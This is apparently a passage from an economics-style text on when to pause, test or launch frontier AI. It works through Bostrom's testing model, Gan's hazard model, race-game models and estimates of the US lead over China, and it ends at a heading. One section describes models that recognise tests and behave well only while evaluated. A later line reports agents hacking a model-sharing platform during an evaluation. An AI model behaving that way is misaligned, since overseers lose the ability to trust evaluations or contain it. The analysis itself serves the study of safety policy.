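A developer can usually work on a system that fails a test and then test it again. Bostrom's model of this process for superintelligence lets the people in charge keep improving and testing a finished system before they launch it.

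At the start, nobody knows the chance that launching the system would cause a catastrophe. It is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work then reduces the risk on a fixed schedule. Progress is very rapid for the first weeks or months, when researchers can finally study the real system. It stays fast for about a year, slows for several years, and eventually becomes very slow.

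A test takes place each time safety work cuts the risk by another 20 percent. The probability that the system fails the test equals its current risk, so a system with a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails 40 percent of the time. After each result, the decision maker updates the odds on the seven starting risk levels, as the developer did after its own pass or fail result.

The average risk is 50 percent at the start and 40 percent by the time of the first test. A pass lowers it to about 24 percent, and a fail raises it to about 64 percent. If the system passes again after another round of safety work, the average falls to about 13 percent, compared with 32 percent at that point without any tests. A single result is weak evidence about small differences in risk, because a system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent.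 Bostrom says the tests are better at separating "clearly terrible" systems from "not obviously terrible" ones.

Every 0.05 years, or about 18 days, the decision maker chooses whether to launch or wait. Bostrom solves the problem by backward induction, as in the deferral tree, but each node also records how far the safety work has progressed and the current odds on the seven levels. The value of launching is the number of quality-adjusted life years that people alive today can expect, with less weight on years in the distant future and some aversion to risk. Some of these people die during the wait, and their deaths play the same role as a developer's delay loss.

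The solution is a policy that depends on the results instead of a launch date. It launches early if the system keeps passing and holds back if the system keeps failing. For comparison, Bostrom also finds the best fixed date for a decision maker who starts with the same odds but has no tests. Testing improves the expected outcome, in some cases by bringing the launch forward and in others by reducing the risk at launch. The gains are small in percentage terms, which Bostrom attributes partly to the assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. (The length of the wait also depends on how quickly safety work makes progress and how many people die in the meantime.)

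This describes a safety decision better than any single deadline does, because a fixed six-month pause lasts just as long for a system that has passed five tests as for one that has failed five. But the model assumes the decision maker will respond to the results. Bostrom acknowledges that the value of testing depends crucially on this, and a developer that bears only 10% of the harm would not respond. The model also includes only the interests of people alive today, so a catastrophe that prevented future generations from existing would count as no worse than the deaths it caused. Finally, it assumes a dangerous system is always more likely to fail a test than a safer one.

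### When the model recognizes the test

That last assumption could be false if a model can tell a test from ordinary use. Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have repeatedly found that frontier models often can. Some models mention the test in their written reasoning, and some behave better when they think they are in one. The problem seems to grow as models become more capable.

A safe model that recognizes a test will behave as it would have anyway, so its chance of passing stays the same. The danger comes from unsafe models that recognize the test and behave well until it is over. If half of all unsafe models do this, a test that would otherwise catch 80 percent of them catches only 40 percent. With L at 100, the test's value falls from 6.1 to 2.1, and the chance that a model that passes is unsafe rises from 2.4 percent to 6.9 percent. The test is worth nothing if it catches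 fewer than 19 percent of unsafe models.

A developer that overestimates how many unsafe models its test catches can do worse than one with no test. If L is 300, a developer without a test shelves the model and loses nothing more. A developer that believes its test catches 80 percent of unsafe models releases those that pass and expects to gain 2.1. But if the test really catches 40 percent, the average result is 8.1 − 18 = −9.9. The same mistake leads to a release with an expected loss whenever L is between 135 and 405.

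More tests may not help, because a model that recognizes one test will probably recognize the next. When L was 100, requiring a pass on two independent tests raised the value from 6.1 to 6.89. But if half of unsafe models recognize both tests, 52 percent of unsafe models will pass both, compared with 60 percent for a single test. The second test also rejects some safe models, and the value stays at about 2.1. In Bostrom's model, a long series of passes would be similarly misleading if the same unsafe system recognized every test.

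The share of unsafe models that a test catches therefore matters most, and developers have few ways to measure it. They can deliberately train models with hidden flaws and count how many the test catches, but they would need many such models. To be 95 percent confident that a test catches at least 92 percent of unsafe models, the minimum when L is 1,000, the test would have to catch 36 of these models in a row. When L is 10,000, it would have to catch about 370. These figures hold only if planted flaws are as hard to find as those that training produces by accident, and they may well be easier.

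## What a pause buys and costs in risk

In the deferral tree, a developer that waits loses part of the model's value but learns about demand. Waiting can also raise or lower the chance of a catastrophe. Safety researchers get more time before the next model exists, but the current models, which may also be dangerous, stay in use for longer.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines both effects in a model of one frontier developer. (Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is not the Joshua Gans whose work on AI adoption came up earlier.)

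### State hazard and step hazard

A hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

Gan uses the distinction between state hazard and step hazard from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard is the risk per month of having a model of a given capability, which may act against its developer's intentions for as long as it is in use. Step hazard is the risk of moving to a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet. A developer that takes twice as long to make the same progress accumulates about twice the state hazard and the same step hazard. During a pause, the developer adds no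 step hazard but continues to accumulate state hazard.

Safety research reduces both kinds:

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, speed is the capability gained per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. In the basic version, knowledge gained on today's model protects every later model equally well.

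### The test for one more month

Suppose the developer pauses for a month and then carries on exactly as it would have done, a month late. Let w be the hazard of standing still, A the cumulative hazard still ahead, and m the amount the month adds to safety knowledge. The extra month adds w to the total hazard. It also reduces everything still ahead by a fraction of about m, which saves m × A. The pause therefore lowers the risk if

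m × A > w.

Gan applies this to a period of very fast progress. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. At the start, A is therefore 1.386, w is 0.00235 a month, and m is 0.0861, so a month's pause saves

0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117.

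Waiting adds very little risk here because the first model is fairly safe and most of the danger is still to come. A month's pause would reduce overall risk even if safety research were only a fiftieth as productive as assumed.

The calculation for a longer pause has to account for the knowledge gained during it. After 12 months, the hazard still ahead has fallen to 1.386 × e^(−12 × 0.0861) = 0.493. The pause itself has added 0.018, which is less than 12 × 0.00235 because the current model also becomes safer. The total hazard is 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent risk.

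In that calculation, safety research keeps its usual 5 percent of the developer's computing power. If the developer also gives safety the 50 percent it normally spends on capability research, safety gets 11 times as much computing power. Gan assumes strongly diminishing returns, so knowledge grows only 2.16 times as fast. A 12-month pause still cuts the risk to 15 percent, provided the developer then follows its original schedule a year late. In another version, the risk is 20 percent because the pause starts at month 1.5 and the developer afterward gives capability research its full share of a much larger supply of chips.

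### Where the numbers come from

The figures of 18 months, 75 percent and 40 percent come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. The group offers the figures "for the sake of example" and stresses that it is uncertain both how fast AI will progress and how hard it will be to make AI safe.

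The AI Futures Project gave 40 percent as the risk under a system in which outside assessors estimate the danger from each company and the government caps it, not as the risk after a pause. Gan treated that system as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, then solved for the rate of learning that would produce 40 percent, which was 0.0861 a month. The fall from 75 to 40 percent is therefore an input to the model, so it isn't evidence that a year's pause would nearly halve the risk. The 15 percent is a result of the model, but it depends on the same fitted rate and on a guess about diminishing returns.

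Other people put the risk much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which estimated a 25 percent chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates cover different events and periods, so averaging them would make little sense.

A lower risk estimate changes how much a pause is worth, but not necessarily whether it helps. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and a year's pause reduced the cumulative hazard in the same proportion, the risk would fall to 3.8 percent. The hazard still ahead and the hazard during the pause would both shrink by the same factor, so the test's result would not change. That result depends on how the danger is spread over time and how productive safety research is. Nobody has measured that productivity in units of hazard.

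### When a pause stops helping

At full speed, three quarters of the hazard comes in roughly the last three months. By month 15.9, the hazard still ahead has fallen by only a third, to about 0.93, but the hazard during a pause has risen about 35-fold, to 0.08 a month. The two sides of the test are equal at that point. A later pause with the usual amount of safety research increases the risk, because the developer is holding a dangerous model and little future hazard remains for the research to reduce.

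When a pause stops helping depends on how the developer uses its chips. If it moves the chips used for capabilities work to safety work, a pause helps until month 16.7. If it uses all its chips to serve customers, learning continues at half the usual rate, and a pause helps only until month 14.8.

These results favor pausing early, but the AI Futures Project argues that slowing down late is worth more because more capable AI systems can do more of the safety research. Gan tests this argument by letting the productivity of safety research triple over the period. In a second variation, half of the early knowledge becomes useless by the time the final model arrives. Each case below has a 12-month pause with extra computing for safety.

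| Productivity of safety research | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting to pause makes a noticeable difference only when both changes apply, and then it gains just 3 percentage points. Whether early knowledge remains useful matters much more, because losing half of it doubles the risk that remains after an immediate pause.

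Slowing down can also raise the risk if safety research achieves nothing. One of the proposed rules sets minimum shares of computing for customers and safety, leaving less for capability research. In Gan's version, capability research gets 7.7 percent of computing and the whole period takes 30 months. If the safety research is useless, this rule raises the risk by 5.4 points because the developer spends longer at every level of capability.

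Even then, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the developer's computing power quadruples during the year and the developer then passes through the dangerous levels more quickly. The same pause raises the risk if it starts at month 12.8 or later. The benefit depends on the assumption that a faster step is no more dangerous than a slower one. But one way a pause could backfire, according to Bostrom, is that hardware and algorithms keep improving and an explosive advance follows when the pause ends.

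### A risk ceiling and a deadline

A government might promise that the monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no stage of development will be more than a set number of months late. The AI Futures Project suggests a ceiling of 1 percent a month for each company, which it admits is enormous compared with the American aviation standard of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Gan uses a ceiling of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, about 1.6 percent each, and a deadline of 12 months, based on an estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up.

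Whether anybody can keep both promises depends on the productivity of safety research. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The developer needs enough knowledge to reduce it by that factor, which means S must reach ln 57, or about 4.05. If all computing went to safety, knowledge would grow by 0.236 a month, so the work would take

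4.05 / 0.236 = 17.2 months.

The developer has 18 + 12 = 30 months. If the productivity of safety research were less than 17.2 / 30 = 0.57 times the fitted value, the developer could not keep both promises under any plan.

That is a minimum, because a developer that gives all its computing to safety can't build the final model. Gan also describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The developer does only safety research for a year. It then follows its original schedule, which by then needs an eighth of its computing instead of half, and gives the rest to safety. At 0.69, the remaining risk is 8 percent. Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If the government could rule out productivity below the fitted value, a different plan would reduce that loss to 4.1 percent. It is unknown whether any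 plan works if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value.

A ceiling on the monthly hazard does not cap the total risk, which accumulates over time. A monthly hazard of 0.0492 sustained for 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. A ceiling can even increase the total risk when safety research is unproductive, because the developer then spends years just below it. If the productivity of safety research is a quarter of the fitted value and full speed still carries a 75 percent risk, slowing development to stay under the ceiling causes a 52-month delay and raises the total risk by 20 percentage points.

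At full speed, the hazard passes the ceiling at month 13.1, so a developer that pauses after that has already broken the first promise.

### Learning by waiting, by use and by having the model

The test treats m as one number, but a developer can learn about danger in several ways, and a pause stops some of them. If only use of the next model can reveal a danger, as Gans assumed, m is zero and a pause only prolongs exposure to current models. If evidence arrives over time even without that use, as Acemoglu and Lensman assumed, m is positive.

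Gan assumes that half of the usual growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated computing and could come, for instance, from observing models that customers already use. A pause that gives all computing to customers therefore still adds to safety knowledge.

In Bostrom's model, researchers learn fastest from a finished but unreleased system, partly because it can help with the research. He assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the next five years, and 2 percent a year after that. The best length of pause depends on the risk today and on when the system arrives.

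| Risk from launching today | Pause if the system already exists | Pause if it arrives in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 1.2 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 1.3 years |

(In the last column, the risk falls by 5 percent a year before the system arrives.)

Many of the recommended pauses last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because the assumed progress slows down at those points. The exact lengths are therefore not very informative, but the reasoning is useful. A developer should pause while it is learning quickly and end the pause when progress no longer justifies the wait. Launching at the recommended time is still not especially safe, since a 50 percent risk falls only to about 26 percent after 1.3 years.

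Bostrom often finds that a decision maker who can also speed up development should do so. With a 50 percent risk and a system five years away, the best plan is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. For a training run, this would mean starting early and waiting between the end of training and release, whereas in the deferral tree it is better to wait before spending the 9. With a delay loss of 10 percent per half-year, holding back a model worth 10 would cost the developer about 0.6 over 3.6 months and about 2.4 over 1.3 years.

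On Gan's numbers, the hazard of standing still just before the end of the 18 months is 0.60 a month. Holding the model at that point for 3.6 months, with the usual safety research, would carry an 84 percent chance of catastrophe. Bostrom's main calculation includes no such hazard, and the harm from waiting is that people go on dying of other causes. Many of his pauses are shorter in a variation where near-finished AI makes the world more dangerous and doubles the death rate.

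The case for a late pause depends on whether developers can contain a model while they study it, which they can't take for granted. The AI Futures Project lists the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, among recent safety incidents, and the OpenAI agents responsible were taking part in an evaluation at the time.

### Whose survival counts

Bostrom describes a simpler model, published by Damon Binder in 2021, that weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk of extinction from everything else. In this model, waiting is right as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a successful launch exceeds the yearly background risk.

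Suppose safety work reduces the launch risk x by 10 percent a year and the background risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year. Waiting another year adds 0.1x to the chance of survival and subtracts 0.001 × (1 − x). The two are equal when x is about 1 percent, so humanity should wait until the launch risk is that low.

Bostrom counts the deaths of individuals instead. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, so their background risk of death is about 2.5 percent a year. He assumes they could live another 1,400 years with it. In his simplest timing model, with the same 10 percent rate of safety progress, people facing a 50 percent launch risk should wait 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. Almost all of the difference between 1 and 19 percent comes from the choice of whose survival to count.

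This is the main target of *Full speed ahead!*, a reply by Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about existential risk. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, and finds this surprising because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to them. He also argues that most people would refuse the gamble if asked. The calculation measures their well-being but mostly ignores their preferences, including any about people not yet born. Haggstrom would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and he points out that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

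Bostrom acknowledges the first limit and leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work. He also says that nobody fully controls the timing, that a badly designed pause could do harm, and that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. Haggstrom replies that an author is still responsible for which analysis he publishes first. That complaint is about priorities and doesn't show an error in the calculation, but it is a good reason not to use the pause lengths as advice to a government, which would need some form of consent and has to consider people who are not yet alive.

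### Putting the hazards into a tree

To include these risks in a binomial tree, an analyst needs two more numbers at each node: the chance x that the run will lead to a catastrophe if it starts there, and the chance z of a catastrophe during the next period of waiting. Both are private risks, so they keep their forecast probabilities. If a catastrophe also destroys the value of the model, the two choices at a node are worth

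start: (1 − x) × V − x × L − 9
wait: (1 − z) × [p × Cu + (1 − p) × Cd] / R − z × L.

Dropping the run is worth zero, assuming that the developer also retires its current model.

Each period of waiting lowers x at the next node. At the fitted rate of learning, six months of safety research multiplies the hazard by e^(−6 × 0.0861), or about 0.6. Safety knowledge depends on how long the developer has waited, not on demand, so an up move followed by a down move still leads to the same node as a down move followed by an up move. If the developer can pause partway through the run, each node must also record how much of the run is complete. Safety test results would split the nodes further.

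Take the deferral tree with a 10 percent delay loss, and suppose that starting now carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. Six months of safety research would lower this to 1.2 percent, and keeping the current model in use for those six months carries a risk of 0.1 percent. (These risks are illustrative, and far below those in Gan's scenario.)

With L at 100, starting now is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 − 9 = −1.2. If demand rises over the next six months, starting then is worth 0.988 × 13.5 − 0.012 × 100 − 9 = 3.14. If demand falls, the developer drops the run. Waiting is therefore worth

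0.999 × 0.424 × 3.14 / 1.02 − 0.001 × 100 = 1.20.

| Harm L | Start now | Wait six months | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.80 | Wait |
| 100 | −1.20 | 1.20 | Wait |
| 300 | −5.20 | 0.01 | Wait, but only just |
| 1,000 | −19.20 | −1.00 | Drop the run |

In the last row, the developer wouldn't start the run even if demand rose, so waiting gains nothing and prolongs the danger from the current model.

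Safety research accounts for only 0.37 of the 1.20. With L at 100, the six-month wait would still be worth 0.83 without any safety research, because the developer would learn about demand. An analyst should report the two amounts separately, since the developer would get the 0.83 even from a pause that made the next model no safer.

The result also depends on how dangerous the current model is. With L at 100, if keeping it in use for six months carried a risk above 1.3 percent, the developer should drop the run and retire the current model instead of waiting. Above about 2.5 percent, waiting would also be worse than starting now.

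## How rivals change the value of waiting

The deferral tree leaves out the chance that a rival will take some or all of the opportunity during the six-month wait. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that, in that time, a rival releases a model that takes 60 percent of the value of the developer's own. The expected loss is 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percent, which equals the break-even delay loss, so waiting is no longer better than starting now.

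Averaging the threat in this way undervalues waiting, because the developer will know whether the rival has arrived before it pays the 9. If demand rises, starting gains 6 when no rival has appeared. If one has, the model is worth only 15 × 0.4 = 6, less than the run's cost, so the developer drops the run. Waiting is worth 1.58, against 1 for starting now, when we include the option to wait another half-year, under the same threat, after bad news about demand. The developer should start at once only if the rival's chance of arriving exceeds about 61 percent per half-year.

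Strong demand probably attracts rivals, which lowers the value of waiting. If the chance that a rival enters is 60 percent after an up move and 20 percent after a down move, waiting is worth 1.07, hardly more than starting now.

A rival gives the developer a reason to hurry only if moving first protects the model's value. The analysis so far assumes that it does, so a developer that starts now keeps the whole 10. If the rival could still take 60 percent of it, starting now would be worth 0.76 × 10 − 9 = −1.4, and the threat would be a reason to wait.

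### Preemption

A rival that is also choosing when to start will respond to what the developer does. Suppose two developers hold the same right and whoever starts first gets the whole market. With a 10 percent delay loss, either one alone would wait until the model was worth 12.65. But if one plans to start at 12.65, the other does better to start at 12.6, so the first should start at 12.5, and so on. This is preemption, in which each developer moves earlier to avoid coming second. It stops just above 9, where starting gains almost nothing and the value of waiting is gone. The ordinary net present value rule then becomes correct again, as Weeds (2000) points out in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*.

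Weeds's 2002 paper also explains why rivals sometimes delay. In its model, two firms decide when to start research on an invention that only one of them can patent. Each firm has a steady chance of making the discovery once it starts, so a firm that starts later can still get there first. Once one firm starts, its rival has less reason to wait, because the first firm may win the patent in the meantime. The first firm therefore gets only a short head start before its rival joins. If that head start is worth little, both firms hold back, and they may wait longer than a firm with no competitor would.

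Frontier AI developers are already sprinting, so this result probably applies better to an untried line of research than to the next large run.

### A catastrophe that strikes everyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds the risk of catastrophic harm to a model of the race and concludes that even an enormous potential loss does not slow the race. In the model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the cognitive work that people do. The first to deploy is the leader, and the other is the follower.

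Let x be the chance that the system causes a catastrophe, D the harm that each player would suffer, and S the follower's share of the prize if all goes well. Only the leader pays the cost I. The payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)(1 − x)V − xD − I
follower: S(1 − x)V − xD.

Each player deploys as soon as leading is at least as good as following. When we set the two payoffs equal, xD appears on both sides and drops out, leaving

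V = I / [(1 − 2S)(1 − x)].

Suppose that I is 9, x is 10 percent, D is 100 and the follower gets nothing. The players deploy once the system is worth 9 / 0.9 = 10, although the leader breaks even only at (9 + 10) / 0.9 = 21.1. If the system is worth 15, leading yields 13.5 − 10 − 9 = −5.5 and following yields −10. Both players rush to deploy because losing 5.5 is better than losing 10. Tan calls the range between 10 and 21.1 the "suicide region."

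| Harm to each player (D) | Players deploy at | Leader breaks even at | Both players together break even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11.1 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 21.1 | 32.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 121.1 | 232.2 |

More harm widens the region without delaying deployment. In the AGI race, the follower suffers the catastrophe too, so holding back does not protect it. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that does not strike first can expect to survive as long as its rival also fears retaliation. Waiting avoids the harm there, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

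By the same reasoning, Tan predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot," would not slow the race, because it would raise only the players' estimate of D. But it could also raise x, which does affect when the players deploy, because an unsafe system earns nothing. If x rises from 10 to 50 percent, they deploy at 18 instead of 10.

These thresholds are based on payoffs at the moment of deployment and do not include volatility. Tan leaves it to later research to price the option to wait.

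### Liability and prize-sharing

One of Tan's remedies is a penalty that only the leader pays if its system proves unsafe. With a penalty of 2D, here 200, the deployment threshold is (9 + 0.1 × 200) / 0.9 = 32.2, exactly where the two players together break even. Tan concedes that nobody could set aside twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller penalty of 50 would still raise the threshold from 10 to 15.6.

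The leader would have to deposit the money before deploying, because a catastrophe might leave nobody to collect it. Tan proposes that the leader forfeit the deposit if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. In the formula, however, the leader pays only if the system is unsafe. If forfeiture is certain, a deposit of 20 deters uncertified deployment as much as a 10 percent chance of losing 200, so the remedy may require a smaller deposit than the formula suggests. It still needs a certifier that both sides trust and an enforcer, which are hard to arrange when the players are countries.

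The other remedy is to give the follower more of the prize. The share that closes the region is

S = xD / (I + 2xD),

which is 34 percent when D is 100 and 48 percent when D is 1,000. At an equal split, nobody gains by leading. Tan suggests a windfall clause, a commitment made in advance to share extreme profits from AI. The difficulty is that a leader with the overwhelming power that the model assumes could refuse to pay.

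### Where the argument breaks down

The harm drops out only if the risk is the same whoever leads. Suppose each player thinks its own system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 15 percent chance. If D is 100, each will deploy at a commercial value of (9 − 5) / 0.9 = 4.4 instead of 10, to keep the system it considers more dangerous from coming first. If D is 180, each will deploy a system with no commercial value. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and gives Anthropic as an example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, denies that the company's strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but accepts that being ahead speeds up the field.

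The argument also assumes that the follower gets almost nothing. If the follower gets 30 percent, the players deploy at 25 and the leader breaks even at 30.2, so most of the region disappears. A near-zero share might be right for a system that gives its owner lasting military dominance, but it is wrong for an ordinary frontier release today, because several developers sell competing models at once.

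A larger problem is that Tan's equation compares leading now with letting the rival lead now. It leaves out what happens if both wait. Suppose two developers can each race or hold back, for a prize worth 6 after costs. A lone racer wins the prize, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A catastrophe costs each of them 100. Its chance is 2 percent if both hold back and 10 percent if both race. The table shows one developer's average payoff under two assumptions about the risk when only one of them races. (The figures are illustrative.)

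| Developer | Rival | Payoff if one racer creates a 10% risk | Payoff if one racer creates a 6% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | −7 | −7 |
| Holds back | Races | −10 | −6 |
| Races | Holds back | −4 | 0 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 1 | 1 |

If one racer is enough to create the full risk, a developer facing a racing rival gains 3 by racing too, however large the harm. This is Tan's result. But if the rival holds back, the developer should also hold back, because its payoff is 1 if it holds back and −4 if it races.

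If one developer's restraint lowers the risk to 6 percent, the harm now affects its choice. Holding back gives up 3 of the prize but avoids an expected loss of 0.04 × 100 = 4, so it is the better choice whatever the rival does. That remains true as long as the harm to each developer exceeds 75.

If the main danger is that the first very capable system will escape control, a single developer that keeps racing may be enough to cause it. Restraint should lower the total risk if each developer's models are a separate source of danger, or if a leader with no close rivals takes more care.

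### When cooperation is stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, also assume that one racer creates the full risk, yet they find that cooperation can be stable. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gains A, the second gains B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerated. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates has a probability f, less than half, of coming first. Neither country will want to abandon mutual restraint if

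c > (0.5 − f)(A − B).

The right-hand side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. With A at 20, B at 5 and f at 0.2, it is 4.5. If c is lower, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. People who say AI developers can't stop often assume this structure, but the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes it. If c is higher, restraint by both is stable, but so is acceleration by both. Restraint then depends on each country believing that the other will hold back, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification.

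Profits earned on the way to AGI make restraint harder. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and a country that accelerates alone earns 1 more in each round before it arrives. If both countries choose their pace once and keep to it, restraint requires c to exceed 13.5, compared with 4.5 without those profits.

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, not during one. In both models, a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. The models differ on whether mutual restraint is possible, which depends on what each side can observe and believe about the other. Tan's doubts about voluntary pauses therefore rest less on the algebra than on the assumption that the rival will keep going.

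*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance until they stop for good, and observation is central to the model. A firm continues whatever its rival does if further development would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the hazard over the same period. Once the hazard is larger, each firm prefers to stop if the other does. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would favor a pause if every competitor paused.

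If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by that point. If each firm finds out slowly enough, or doubts that the other is rational, they may race until disaster strikes. Better monitoring can occasionally backfire, because a firm that will quickly notice its rival stopping is tempted to let the rival stop first.

A second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety improves at a fixed rate, and danger arises only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. When the hazard is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or keeping pace with safety can be stable. When the hazard is high, constant racing is no longer stable. A leader may pause while the follower catches up, and then both advance at the pace of safety.

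In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's own speed determines the hazard, and a disaster would end the leader's profits, so greater danger encourages restraint. This is the opposite of Tan's result. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they release them. Root (2026) suggests in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding shared risks that build up over time to a model of the US–China race could likewise create conditions for cooperation.

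In other models, competition can outweigh such incentives. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, show that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them, much as in Tan's region.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative example, using the same 18-month period of fast progress as the single-developer model. Three companies compete for a prize, and each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. Under a common rule, another month of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing company would accept the delay only for a reduction of at least 0.083, about 33 times as much. With the common rule, the period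 lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 6 percent.

Gan chose the strength of competition to make the racing companies take 18 months, so the gap doesn't measure how strongly real companies compete. The model is more useful for comparing policies. If one company slows down alone, the risk falls much less than under a rule for all three. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It requires safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't slow the race in this model.

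People playing a simplified race game behaved similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' unsafe choices depended on their fear of falling behind, their opponent's moves and their own early choices, as well as their appetite for risk.

### How much time a lead allows

How long one side can pause alone without falling behind depends on its lead. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported in September that Western experts generally put the United States about six months ahead of China. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

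Other reports describe a shrinking gap. An expert quoted in Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) called it "narrow and fragile." According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence measured a performance gap of 6 percent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October. Converting these performance differences into months requires knowing how long the last few points take to gain.

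Leads between American developers are harder to state in months. PitchBook's half-life for benchmark leads measures how quickly they fade, not how long they are now. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but he does not say how much time it lost by doing so. A company that pauses alone will probably lose ground to its American competitors well before China catches up.

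If all American developers had a six-month lead and paused together while Chinese developers kept their current pace, they could pause for six months before losing the lead. Working at half speed would use up the same lead in 12 months and gain the same six months of extra time. To stay at least two months ahead, the Americans would have to end a full pause after four months. They could wait longer if Chinese progress depended on copying American models, since there would be fewer new ones to copy.

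Gan's single-developer model has a one-year deadline. With the model's fitted numbers, a six-month pause at the start would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 57 percent, and a full-year pause would reduce it to 40 percent.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that one or two extra years of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. That much time is two to four times the estimated lead over China, so China would probably have to slow down too. Amodei proposes global coordination but rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years and probably an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking a deal, and resume only if the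 talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

Smaller measures fit within a six-month lead. Amodei has suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A six-week delay to one pretraining run, like the delay Anthropic has announced, would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

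## Turning the valuation into a rule to start, pause or halt

A solved tree gives the best action at every node, but the developer still has to work out which node it has reached. Demand may have risen by 30 percent when the tree allowed only for a rise of 50 percent, and a safety test may produce a long report with no single number. Stopping a run after months of work is also harder than it looked when the analyst drew the tree. The developer should therefore turn the solution into a written rule before it spends the money.

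### What the rule contains

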